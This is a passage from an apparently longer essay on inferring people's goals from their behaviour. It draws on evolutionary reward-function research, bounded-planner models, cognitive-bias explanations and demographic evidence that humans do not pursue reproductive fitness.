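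### Explanations that fit anything

A modeller who can freely choose the environments can make almost any planner optimal, just as one who can freely choose the planner's limits can. For example, if the driver wants to get home early, the slow road is her best choice in any distribution of environments where the highway usually floods and she cannot find out in time whether it has.

The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this objection to a related family of theories, in which the mind combines evidence with prior beliefs in a nearly optimal way. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), they argue that researchers can adjust the assumed beliefs and goals until any result seems optimal. A just-so story is a plausible explanation of a trait's usefulness that someone makes up after observing the trait.

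One of Bowers and Davis's examples is the illusion that objects move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog. A 2002 theory explained it by assuming that people expect most things to move slowly and rely on this expectation when they see poorly. Its proposers admitted they had no direct evidence for that assumption. Later experiments found that people often overestimate the speed of fast objects at low contrast. Defenders of the theory answered that it could fit this result too, if people expect high speeds to be more common than moderate ones. Bowers and Davis object that the only support for this new assumption is the result it has to explain.

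Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball goes, but they nearly always jump early. One analysis explained this as rational by assuming that goalkeepers feel worse after conceding a goal standing still than after diving and conceding. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but note that researchers would also have called waiting optimal if goalkeepers had waited. A system that assumed goalkeepers plan well would have to infer that they care about looking as if they tried. This may be true, but the inference rests on the assumption, not on evidence about what goalkeepers want.

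Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, defend Bayesian theories by distinguishing a framework from a model. They say that a framework, such as evolution by natural selection, is a way of building explanations that no experiment can refute, although experiments can refute the assumptions of a particular model. They say their models are no more flexible than others and that the assumptions are only easier to see. In their view, nobody can call behaviour optimal without stating the problem it solves, so a model of this type is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. Most such models do not aim to show that people are optimal, but Griffiths and colleagues agree that researchers who do claim this need strong constraints on their assumptions. They cite a 2006 study that measured how various quantities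 are actually distributed and derived its predictions from those measurements. Bowers and Davis replied that it was not always clear what these explanations offer beyond the claim that people perform nearly optimally.

This defence helps less with goal inference. A hypothesis about which problem someone is solving includes a hypothesis about what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that behaviour alone can't test the hypothesis about what they want. Someone therefore has to measure the environment distribution, which is the stricter standard that Griffiths and colleagues accept for claims of optimality.

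### What evolution could not reach

Some human mistakes may not be optimal in any environment. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg ask when people could hope to improve on an evolved organism. If a change would be such an advantage, why has evolution not already made it? The reference article *Evolution heuristic* summarises their three possible answers:

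- *Changed tradeoffs.* The environment is different from the one in which the trait evolved.
- *Value discordance.* Evolution selects for fitness, while people judge a change by other standards, such as welfare.
- *Evolutionary restrictions.* Natural selection could not produce the better version with what it had available.

The evolutionary proposal applies the first answer, since it treats today's biases as good solutions to older problems. The second answer concerns the objective, which the next section discusses. The third is a problem for the proposal, because it means that some biases may not be explained by any environment. An article from the think tank IEET gives several reasons why evolution may miss a better design. There may not have been enough time, or every small step towards the design may have made the organism worse off. The necessary materials may also have been unavailable,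 which is why humans don't have diamond tooth enamel.

Dasgupta and Maskin mention a possible case in pigeons, which still feel the urge to switch after learning to avoid temptation by pressing a key. It would be simpler if the urge turned off once experience had shown it to be harmful, and they find it puzzling that animals don't seem to work this way. They suggest that such a mechanism may be too hard to implement in a body.

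Human perception may have limits of this sort too. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments in which people had to judge which of several possibilities they were seeing. Most of the information their senses took in did not reach the decision stage. This loss may be optimal because carrying more information would take too many resources, or it may be an accident of how the brain evolved, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases.

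A modeller could deal with this by searching for the best planner among those evolution could have reached, instead of all those a brain could run. But nobody knows which planners evolution could have reached, and letting the modeller choose them would make it even easier to fit an explanation afterwards. It is safer to give some prior probability to planners that are not optimal in any environment.

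### Tests for a distribution chosen to fit

The simplest precaution is to fix the distribution before looking at the behaviour it must explain. Bowers and Davis ask whether each assumption has any support apart from the data it explains. The slow-speed assumption fails this test, while the measured quantities in the 2006 study pass. The same distribution should then apply to other biases without adjustment. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis warn in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* that researchers may select both the tasks and the models that make people seem rational. A modeller should therefore choose the tasks in advance and report the failures.

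Testing distributions of environments that ought to be wrong also helps. If a modeller can reproduce a bias equally well with savannah, coral reef and random terrain, refitting the penalty on thinking each time, then the choice of terrain does not explain the bias. Jagadish and colleagues' comparison with a handmade distribution is a mild version of this check.

The comparison should also include planners that are not optimal in any environment. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing every combination of decision strategy and source of imprecision. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell a wrong strategy from a sound one that the brain carries out inexactly. If a wrong strategy fits best even when the imprecision is free to vary, adding environments until some strategy becomes optimal would only hide the strategy's failure.

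The strongest tests involve changing the environment and checking whether people respond as predicted. If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, people should reverse their choices less often once long experience has taught them that rewards arrive exactly on schedule. The formula at the start of this section predicts that the driver should compare routes twice as often if the fastest road changes four times as often. If people learn the statistics of the roads they use, drivers in cities with frequent closures should compare routes about as often as the formula predicts. If they instead inherit a fixed rule from ancestors whose paths seldom changed, they should compare routes equally rarely in every city.

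## Choosing the objective: why evolution would give a limited planner goals other than fitness

After fixing a planner's limits and environments, a modeller still needs an objective to score it by. Fitness is a candidate because of natural selection. Armstrong and Mindermann object that using fitness mistakes evolution's goals for human goals, but their objection applies to only one of three claims people might make about planning and fitness.

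### Three claims about planning and fitness

- *People want fitness.* The reward function that guides their planning values copies of their genes, and it values everything else only as a means to more copies.
- *Selection favoured human planners because they raised fitness.* This explains why a way of planning spread, but leaves open what the planners' reward functions contain.
- *Human planners are nearly optimal for what people want now.* Within their limits, people get about as much as they can of the things they value.

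A driver might reuse old routes because this habit saved her ancestors time, and it might now get her home with little effort. But she can still want a quiet evening and no children.

To infer a person's goals from the road she takes, a system estimates how likely she would be to take it if she wanted a given thing and planned as well as a human brain can. This relies on the claim that people plan well for what they want, at least in some range of environments. Evolutionary selection only gives a reason to believe that claim. The system would need to assume that people want fitness only if the modeller took the shortcut of finding the planner that maximises fitness and treating fitness as the person's own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection defeats that version of the proposal, but not the version in their own paragraph, in which the agent optimises "its rewards".

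Anyone who gives up the claim that people want fitness has to explain why selection for fitness produced other goals, and work out whether it also produced planners that are good at reaching them. If people did want fitness, the second question wouldn't arise, because a planner that was good for fitness would automatically be good for what they want.

### A forager that cannot foresee its offspring

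A hypothetical forager plans two steps, carries out the plan, and then plans again. At each step it can move left, move right or eat, which gives nine possible plans. Food is one step to its left or right at the start of each plan. Every meal produces one offspring five steps later.

Suppose the forager values only offspring. Its best plan is to step towards the food and eat, but the offspring would arrive at step seven and the forager looks only two steps ahead, so all nine plans score 0. (If an earlier meal is about to produce an offspring, every plan's score rises by the same amount.) The forager picks at random and finds the food one time in nine. If it values food instead, the plan that reaches the food scores 1 and the other eight score 0.

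| Goal | Steps ahead | Plans to compare | Average offspring from 90 steps of foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Food | 2 | 9 | 45 |
| Offspring | 7 | 2,187 | 45 |

A forager that wants offspring can do as well as one that wants food, but only by comparing 243 times as many plans. If the extra thinking uses any time or energy, selection will favour the forager that wants food.

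An observer who assumed that this forager wanted offspring would conclude that it looks at least seven steps ahead, even though it looks only two. If eating stopped producing offspring, the observer would count every meal as a mistake, although the forager would still be getting what it wants.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, state the general problem. Take an agent $A$ with a fixed way of learning and planning, a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible reward functions, and a distribution $P$ of environments. The *optimal reward function* is the one that leads the agent to the most fitness:

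$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the life history that results when the agent pursues $r$ in environment $E$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. The agent tries only to maximise $r$. Fitness is one of the candidate goals, so the best reward function produces at least as much fitness as pursuing fitness directly would. Singh and his colleagues used simulations to test whether other goals produce more.

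The first simulated animal lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one unit of fitness for each step it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal cannot eat while it is thirsty. The locations of food and water differ from one life to the next, and the animal has 75,000 steps to learn them. Of the 3,240 reward functions tried, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward function penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so highly that the animal ate too rarely.

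In a second world, the food is in two boxes and escapes unless the animal eats immediately after opening one. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more rewarding than most other things a hungry animal could do. The animal therefore opened boxes for 10,000 steps without finding food and was ready when food appeared. Singh and colleagues compare this to play.

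The largest effect appears in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the same group (Singh, Lewis and colleagues). A bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird plans far ahead but treats what it currently sees as a full description of the world, so it expects worms where it has eaten before. When eating was its only reward, it got stuck and ate about 1.1 worms in a life of 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function mostly rewarded actions the bird had not taken recently and gave only a little weight to eating. With it, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

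### Different limits call for different goals

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm but directly varied how far ahead it could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. At each depth, they compared a bird rewarded only for eating with one whose reward function could also favour actions it had not taken recently. At depth 0, both moved at random. At depth 8, the bird could foresee a meal from anywhere on the grid, and rewarding only eating was already best. At the depths in between, the extra reward helped, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

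Three further experiments gave the bird a faulty picture of its world. In one, it could not see distant worms. In another, it could not tell two squares of a dark room apart. In the third, it did not understand that a fan would blow it away from the worm. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps. The benchmark in the first row is an agent that remembers where it has already looked. In the other two rows, the benchmark is the best agent that avoids the problem area.

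| Fault | Random movement | Reward for eating only | Best reward function | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Confuses squares in the dark room | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Misunderstands the fan | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In both the dark-room and fan environments, the best reward function penalised visits to places where the bird's predictions kept failing, which a psychologist might call anxiety. The reward function tuned for the dark room also worked well with the fan (78.2 worms), and the one tuned for the fan worked equally well in the dark room (89.6). A goal that compensates for a weakness in the planner can therefore be useful in more than one environment, as an inherited goal would have to be.

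These experiments show why fitness can be a poor goal, but not which goals humans inherited. The researchers built most of the worlds themselves and limited the search to a few kinds of reward, which they chose to counter weaknesses they already knew about. A fifth experiment used a standard task that others had designed, in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the arm for height helped at every level of detail in its learning except the coarsest.

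The best goals for a limited agent can even reverse its designer's ranking of outcomes. In a simulation in Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy to learn, but to catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. An agent that lives for between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn fishing but not enough time to benefit from it, so its best reward function strongly rewards eating worms and strongly penalises eating fish. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favours fish and penalises worms. An observer who assumed that the shorter-lived agent shared its designer's goals would therefore be wrong about which food it preferred.

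Finding a good reward function also takes computation. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) accounted for this by letting the agent search for better rewards during its own life, which left less computation for planning. In one foraging task, the agent did better with this search when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, it did better by planning more deeply for the designer's goal. If people also adjust their goals in this way, evolution would explain only part of what an adult wants.

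### Goals that replace missing knowledge

Several economists explain goals other than fitness by what an organism doesn't know. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, summarise the economist Arthur Robson's argument that organisms in unfamiliar surroundings have to learn from experience which foods are good for them. An organism that valued only descendants would have too few births to learn from, whereas one with a taste for certain nutrients would get feedback at every meal. Suppose a better diet raises the yearly chance of a child from 30% to 40%. Someone judging by births alone would need about 180 years on each diet before the expected difference was twice its standard error.

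Samuelson and Swinkels add a model with a single decision. An animal can eat something or leave it. It succeeds, say by surviving to breed, with probability $p$ if it eats and $q$ if it doesn't. It cannot observe these probabilities, so it forms an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $p - q$, using the same rule for every kind of evidence. It gets 1 unit of utility from success and $y$ from the act of eating, and therefore eats when $y + \delta > 0$. Fitness is highest when

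$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,\big] = 0$$

In other words, the animal should feel indifferent exactly when eating and not eating are equally good for its chances.

If the true difference averages $0.1 + 0.5\delta$, the best value of $y$ is 0.2. When an animal expects a meal to lower its chances by 0.1, the meal actually raises them by 0.05 on average, and the animal's taste for eating leads it to the right choice. The less informative its estimates are, the stronger this taste should be. If the difference averages $0.1 + 0.1\delta$, the best $y$ is 1, which is enough to override almost any belief. Samuelson and Swinkels think this explains why people cannot go long without blinking, since they rarely have good evidence that doing so would be wise.

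The model can also produce temptation. People may have good information about whether a hunt is dangerous but poor information about whether next year will bring a famine. Selection would then favour people who follow their judgement about hunting but find it hard to refuse food in front of them. A utility function in which an uneaten steak within reach makes a person worse off could achieve both. Someone with this utility function may order the steak and still wish they had never entered the restaurant. Evans and colleagues treated the man who avoids the donut shop as someone who overweights rewards close at hand, which is a fault in his planner. For Samuelson and Swinkels, the pain of passing up the donut is part of what he wants to avoid, so his detour may not be a mistake.

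Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, divide knowledge between selection and the individual. Over many generations, selection can build in a preference for a certain amount of fat, while the individual knows what food is available today. Let $s$ be the amount that the ancestral record supports, $t$ the amount that the individual's own evidence supports, and $\lambda$ the share of the total precision that comes from the ancestral record. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, the best choice is $\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t$. A person makes this choice without knowing the ancestral record if they maximise the expected value of

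$$U = \text{fitness} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(x - s)^2$$

where $x$ is the amount they eat.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75, the ancestral record supports eating 10 units of food, and the person's own evidence supports 6. Someone who cared only about fitness would eat 6. The built-in taste has a weight of 3 and raises this to 9, which makes the best use of both sources. If conditions change and the right amount falls to 2, a person whose own evidence correctly supports 2 will still eat 8. In this model, people value offspring but would give up some expected offspring for food.

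Rayo and Robson note that hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because hikers cross so many. They suggest that selection fixed people's response to bears long ago but left them to judge rivers for themselves, since they often have good reasons to cross one. They also find it plausible that a 10-kilometre walk feels less tiring with a magnificent view than on the way to work. The driver's liking for the river may likewise be a goal in its own right, whatever its past effect on fitness.

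In a 2007 paper, Luis Rayo and Gary Becker assumed that happiness has a highest and a lowest level and that people cannot notice very small differences in it. Happiness then guides choices best if it depends on success relative to a moving standard, such as a person's own past or the success of their peers. People would get used to their gains and want more. A system built to infer a fixed reward function might mistake this for a change of mind.

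### When fitness would be the best goal

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that valuing only descendants is best for an agent that interprets its evidence correctly. The agent can even misjudge clear cases, as long as it is right on average when it thinks two options are equally good. Rayo and Robson reach a similar result for an individual who knows everything that selection has in effect recorded. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that agents without limits gain nothing from goals other than their designer's. In their experiment on planning depth, the advantage of other goals did disappear at 8 steps.

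Humans are far from meeting these conditions. Someone who valued only having descendants would have to foresee how a meal, a friendship or a change of job affects births decades later, and would need accurate beliefs about nutrition and disease that no one had until recently.

This makes the version of the proposal that Armstrong and Mindermann criticise hard to defend even on its own terms. The proposal explains human biases by limits on computation, but those same limits favour the evolution of goals other than fitness. A modeller who accepts these limits should therefore expect people to want food, safety and company for their own sake. Whether people's behaviour fits this expectation is an empirical question.

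### Whether selection makes people good at getting what they want

The evolutionary proposal still has to show that planners that raised fitness also serve people's own goals. Selection acts on behaviour, which depends on both the planner and the reward function. The optimal reward problem searches for the best goal for a fixed planner, and the evolutionary proposal does the reverse. Natural selection can change both the planner and the goal, so a fault in one can persist if the other compensates for it.

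Samuelson and Swinkels's animal illustrates this. Suppose again that the true difference averages $0.1 + 0.5\delta$ and that $y$ is 0.2. If the animal estimates that eating will lower its chances by 0.3, it declines, because $0.2 - 0.3$ is negative. Declining is right for fitness, since eating would lower its chances by 0.05 on average. But the animal also enjoys eating, so by its own standard the meal is worth $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$ and declining is a mistake. It makes the same mistake whenever its estimate lies between −0.6 and −0.2. Selection does not favor correcting the animal's beliefs, because its taste for food already leads to the fittest choice that its evidence allows. Giving it accurate beliefs would help it get what it wants but lower its fitness.

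The opposite pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, in which both the planner and the reward function are reversed, are an extreme case of the same problem. A pair and its opposite produce the same behaviour, so selection for behaviour favours neither, although a reversal that takes extra computation would slightly reduce fitness.

There are still reasons to expect human planners to be roughly competent. People use much the same abilities to find food, avoid danger and make friends, so a planner that often failed to reach its goals would do damage in many parts of life, and a taste that made up for its errors about food would not fix those about friends. Rayo and Robson also consider an animal whose utility is 1 for the fittest action in each situation and 0 for every other action, which is close to the greedy pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. They think evolution is unlikely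 to have produced such an animal, because it would need an immense list of instructions, and an animal that draws its own conclusions would probably be more efficient.

These arguments make it plausible that people plan fairly well for their own goals, but they don't show how well. The clicking experiments and the bus forecasts are more direct evidence. Their participants pursued points, which had no ancestral value, and often allocated their effort sensibly. A modeller could rely on such results without assuming anything about evolution, at least for similar tasks.

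### Errors that serve fitness at the person's expense

Some biases may persist because they raised fitness, even though they make people worse at getting what they want. These biases don't have to save mental effort.

Psychologists report that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that this gap may serve fitness. If experience changes how much people enjoy things later, people who anticipate those changes may make choices that are worse for fitness. Separating the utility that guides choice from the utility people experience reduces this problem. On this account, a person who works for years towards a promotion and then hardly enjoys it has not simply thought too little. A system that observes their choices can learn what they pursue, but it would need a normative assumption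 to decide whether to help them get the promotion or the enjoyment.

The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed a wider explanation in 2000, which they call *error management*. When one kind of mistake costs more than another, a good decision-maker errs towards the cheaper kind. If a missed opportunity costs $b$ and a false alarm costs $c$, one should act when the probability that the opportunity is real exceeds

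$$\frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a smoke alarm should ring when the probability of fire reaches 1%. This threshold is consistent with the owner's aims. A conflict arises when natural selection sets a person's alarm threshold by how much each kind of error harms fitness, but the person weighs those errors differently.

Haselton and Buss's best-known example is that men overestimate women's sexual interest. They argue that ancestral men lost more offspring by missing a willing partner than by making an unwelcome advance. Suppose this bias leads a man today to act whenever the real chance of interest is above 5%, although he minds rejection as much as he would enjoy success. Given those preferences, he should act only when the chance is above 50%. A system that assumed he weighed the risks well would infer that he values success 19 times as much as he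 minds rejection.

In surveys, men tend to rate women's sexual interest higher than women rate it themselves. Haselton and Buss also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because trusting an unreliable partner was worse for them than doubting a reliable one, and their studies supported this. The standard of accuracy is weak, however, because women may understate their own interest in a survey and men may overstate their commitment. If so, the other sex's estimates are less biased than they look. People can also respond to one error being worse than another by acting more cautiously or boldly while holding accurate beliefs, so the theory still has to explain why selection would distort belief instead of only changing the threshold for action.

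Self-deception offers such a reason. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1976 that when animals deceive one another, selection favours those that can detect deception, and therefore also favours deceivers who don't know they are deceiving, because they give fewer signs of lying. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele told some participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test. These participants became more confident of their own results, and higher confidence helped them persuade others. This supports a link between persuasion and overconfidence, but doesn't establish that the link evolved for this purpose, since people could also learn during their lives that confidence helps them persuade others.

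Self-deception can harm people even when it helps them persuade others. A founder who overrates her company may win over investors and then put her own savings into it. More time to think may not help her, because she may use it to find more arguments for what she already believes. By contrast, people in the bus experiments adjusted further from their anchors when the penalty for errors was higher, and less when the penalty for taking time was higher.

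A prior that treats every bias as a way to save effort will therefore lead to wrong inferences about some people. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability that a certain man minds rejection. It then observes him make an advance that had little chance of success, after he had a whole evening to think about it. If he saves effort sensibly, he would do this with probability 0.02 if he minds rejection and 0.8 if he doesn't, so the probability that he minds rejection falls to 18%. If the system had instead assigned a 20% probability to his having an inherited bias, which would lead him to make the advance with probability 0.8 whether or not he minds rejection, the probability that he minds would fall only to 66%.

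## Whether people's behaviour shows that they pursue fitness

A planner with human limits tends to leave more descendants if it wants things like food and company than if it wants descendants. This is a theoretical reason to doubt that people pursue fitness, and birth records are a way to check whether they do.

Birth records can't strictly refute the idea that people pursue fitness. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a childless man's behaviour is consistent with wanting as many children as possible but planning so badly that he never has any. But anyone who uses fitness as the objective for a limited planner also assumes that people plan about as well as their brains allow, and the data can be evidence against the two assumptions together. The most informative cases are choices that would clearly raise fitness with little sacrifice, because limits on thinking can't easily explain why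 people turn them down.

### What people would do if they wanted fitness

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines people who care only about inclusive fitness. They have sex only to reproduce. They eat because they have worked out that they need food to have children, and they give up sweets if sweets reduce their chances. Women past menopause look after their grandchildren until they use up more of the family's resources than their help is worth, and then kill themselves.

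In a rich country today, nearly all children survive and the state pays for much of their schooling and medical care, so a couple who pursued fitness could raise far more than two children. A man could do even better by donating sperm, because a child conceived at a clinic carries as many of his genes as one he raises, and donating takes him only a few hours. The anthropologist Donald Symons imagined that if men wanted fitness, they would compete fiercely to donate, and sperm banks would have to stop male employees from slipping in their own samples.

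Sperm banks advertise for donors and usually pay them. The number of donors understates men's willingness, because clinics reject most applicants and many countries limit how many families one donor may help. But these restrictions don't explain why clinics have to look for applicants. Egg donation is a weaker test, since it involves a course of hormone injections and a minor operation. A woman who wanted fitness would still readily accept both to have a child whom someone else carries and raises.

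Contraception is better evidence, because hundreds of millions of people use it and using it takes foresight. A woman who takes a pill every day for ten years has foreseen that she could become pregnant without it. Someone who wanted fitness might use contraception to space births, but that doesn't explain why a couple would choose sterilisation after two children.

### Fewer births amid growing wealth

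Biologists expect animals to have more young when resources are plentiful. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* describes the opposite in industrialising Europe. As living standards rose between the second half of the nineteenth century and about 1970, the typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three in most countries. People then started their families later, often at around 30, and fertility often fell below two children per woman.

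The decline has since spread to most of the world. According to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*, the global rate was above five births per woman in the 1960s, and more than two-thirds of people now live in countries with too few births to replace the population. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports a global rate of 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

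Fertility rates in many rich countries are much lower. The European Union's was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026). Japan's fell for the tenth year in a row, to 1.14 in 2025, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. South Korea's rose slightly that year, from 0.75 to 0.80, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). For the United States, CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) gives 53.1 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, or about 1.6 children per woman over those 30 years.

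These rates add up one year's births across women of all ages, so they drop for a while whenever women postpone having children, but postponement can't account for a fall from five to two.

Wealth does not fully explain the recent fall in fertility either. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, find that the fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, a news report on their paper, gives 2025 rates of 0.87 children per woman in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.51 in Mexico. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that phones or housing costs explain this. They conjecture that the large organisations and formal qualifications of modern life make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. People who wanted fitness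 would also respond to such pressures, but they would be unlikely to stop at one child in a country where almost every child survives.

National averages don't show what individuals do with extra resources. *Social versus reproductive success* (Vining, 1986) reviewed evidence from modern urban societies and found that people with more wealth, success or measured ability generally had fewer children. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining called the pattern the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection. It conflicted with sociobiologists' assumption that individuals use favourable conditions to spread their genes.

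Later research does not always find that people of higher status have fewer children, especially among men. Liu and Lummaa (2013) object that Vining relied on the fertility of married people, even though low-status men are more likely never to marry. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compares brothers, which removes many differences between families. Men in the lowest IQ category had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, and men in the highest had 0.14 more. But among the Chilean women in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, those of higher social position had fewer children, as Vining would have expected.

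Status may therefore still help men have children, mainly by helping them find a partner. But the most able men could support far more than an extra 0.14 children. These corrections weaken Vining's pattern, but they don't suggest that anyone maximises fitness.

### Whether smaller families pay off later

Having fewer children can leave a person with more descendants. In the Kalahari Desert, !Kung mothers carry their children for longer where there are more predators and so conceive the next child later, according to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) followed three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced.

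Many evolutionary demographers have suggested that small modern families work in the same way. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why the trade-off might have become steeper. Children no longer contribute to the family's income, fewer relatives can help with childcare, and skilled work requires a long education. Parents who divide their money among fewer children can therefore give each a better start, and those children may later have larger or more secure families.

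Suppose a couple has two children instead of four, so they begin with half as many descendants. If each of their descendants has $a$ times as many children as each descendant of the larger family, the smaller family catches up after $k$ generations, where

$$a^k = 2$$

An advantage of 26% per generation would close the gap in three generations. At 10%, overtaking the larger family would take eight generations, or more than two centuries. A study that counts only children, or even grandchildren, could therefore miss the benefit. But as Collins points out in *Socioeconomic status versus fitness*, the investment raises fitness only if it eventually produces more descendants.

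Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with unusually complete records. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They knew the occupation of each person's parents and the number of children in the household, and used national registers to find all the descendants born by the end of 2009. The parents had 3.2 children on average, and the people born at the hospital had 1.7.

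Small families did help children to get ahead. The table gives differences in standard deviations, adjusted for birth weight, the mother's age and several other characteristics.

| Outcome for people born 1915–1929 | Advantage of growing up with 1–2 children in the family instead of 7 or more | Advantage of parents in higher non-manual instead of unskilled work |
|---|---|---|
| School marks | 0.33 | 0.41 |
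| Entering university | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Family income | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The benefits of a small family were greatest for children whose parents already had a good social position. Most of these effects lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, though they were much weaker. The size of the original family explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the people born at the hospital, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

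The smaller families did not lead to more descendants in later generations. Their grandchildren and great-grandchildren were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person born at the hospital. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, and multiplied the number by the share of genes the descendant had in common with that person. A grandchild who could expect to have two more children added 0.5. Estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a person had, up to the largest families, whereas it would have started to fall at some point if smaller families increased fitness.

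This is strong evidence against a delayed benefit, at least within the generations covered. But the data are observational, and healthier or more family-minded people may have both more children and more grandchildren, which could hide a real trade-off. The records also come from one part of a country with a generous welfare state, where growing up in a large family may do less harm than elsewhere.

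*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* names several theoretical models of how low fertility could increase fitness in the long run. In one of them, by Boone and Kessler, high status protects a family in rare disasters such as famines. The Swedish data can't test this model, because the people born in Uppsala and their descendants did not live through a famine. But the social advantage of a small family had mostly faded after three generations, so a disaster would have to come fairly soon for the family to benefit.

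Helping relatives doesn't make small families consistent with pursuing fitness either. Goodman and colleagues counted only direct descendants, but someone who forgoes one child would have to help their siblings have two extra children to make up for it. There is little sign of this where those siblings are also having small families.

Childlessness is the hardest case for any theory based on investment in children. The people born at the hospital had 1.7 children on average, but those with any children had 2.3, so about a quarter must have had none. Some of them died young, and others could not have children or never found a partner. But such a theory does not easily explain why anyone would choose to have none, since they would have no children to invest in.

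### Goals that have stopped raising fitness

The other evolutionary explanation is that small families do reduce fitness, and people have them because they pursue goals that led to more descendants in the past but lead to fewer under modern conditions. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, whose theory Goodman and colleagues describe, suggests that selection led people to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of children they have against both. Until recently, wealth and status reliably meant more surviving children. Now nearly all children survive anyway, while competition for good jobs has made it much more expensive to raise a successful one.

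The Swedish results match Kaplan's theory, since small families raised children's social position without producing more descendants. The latest birth figures are harder to reconcile with it, because the recent decline is concentrated among the poor, while the Swedish gains from having few children were largest in well-off families. This doesn't rule the theory out, because richer parents had often cut back long before and had less room to go lower. Poorer parents may also be copying richer ones without getting the same benefit.

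A simpler theory is that fertility fell because of contraception. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* sets out a version in which selection never shaped people to choose the best family size. It gave them a desire for sex, which led to children until modern contraception separated the two. This explains why people are content to have sex without reproducing, but not why European births began to fall in the nineteenth century, long before the contraceptive pill. Couples were already limiting their families when doing so was harder, which suggests that they wanted fewer children.

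Both theories depend on a distinction that Symons and, separately, Tooby and Cosmides drew in 1990. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of its effects in past generations. A person *executes* an adaptation by responding to the cues it evolved to respond to, whatever the consequences today. A person who *maximised* fitness would consider today's consequences and act differently when those consequences changed. Tooby and Cosmides argue that organisms, including humans, execute adaptations. Symons concluded that counting people's children today is a poor way to find out which of their traits are adaptations, because that depends on the traits' past effects. Birth records can therefore show that people do not pursue fitness even if selection shaped the goals they do pursue.

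The two ideas make different predictions when a cue and its old consequences no longer occur together. People still want sex when contraception prevents offspring, whereas a fitness maximiser would lose interest. Few men seek out sperm donation, which provides offspring without sex, courtship or a child to love. People buy artificial sweeteners because they provide the sweetness of food without the energy.

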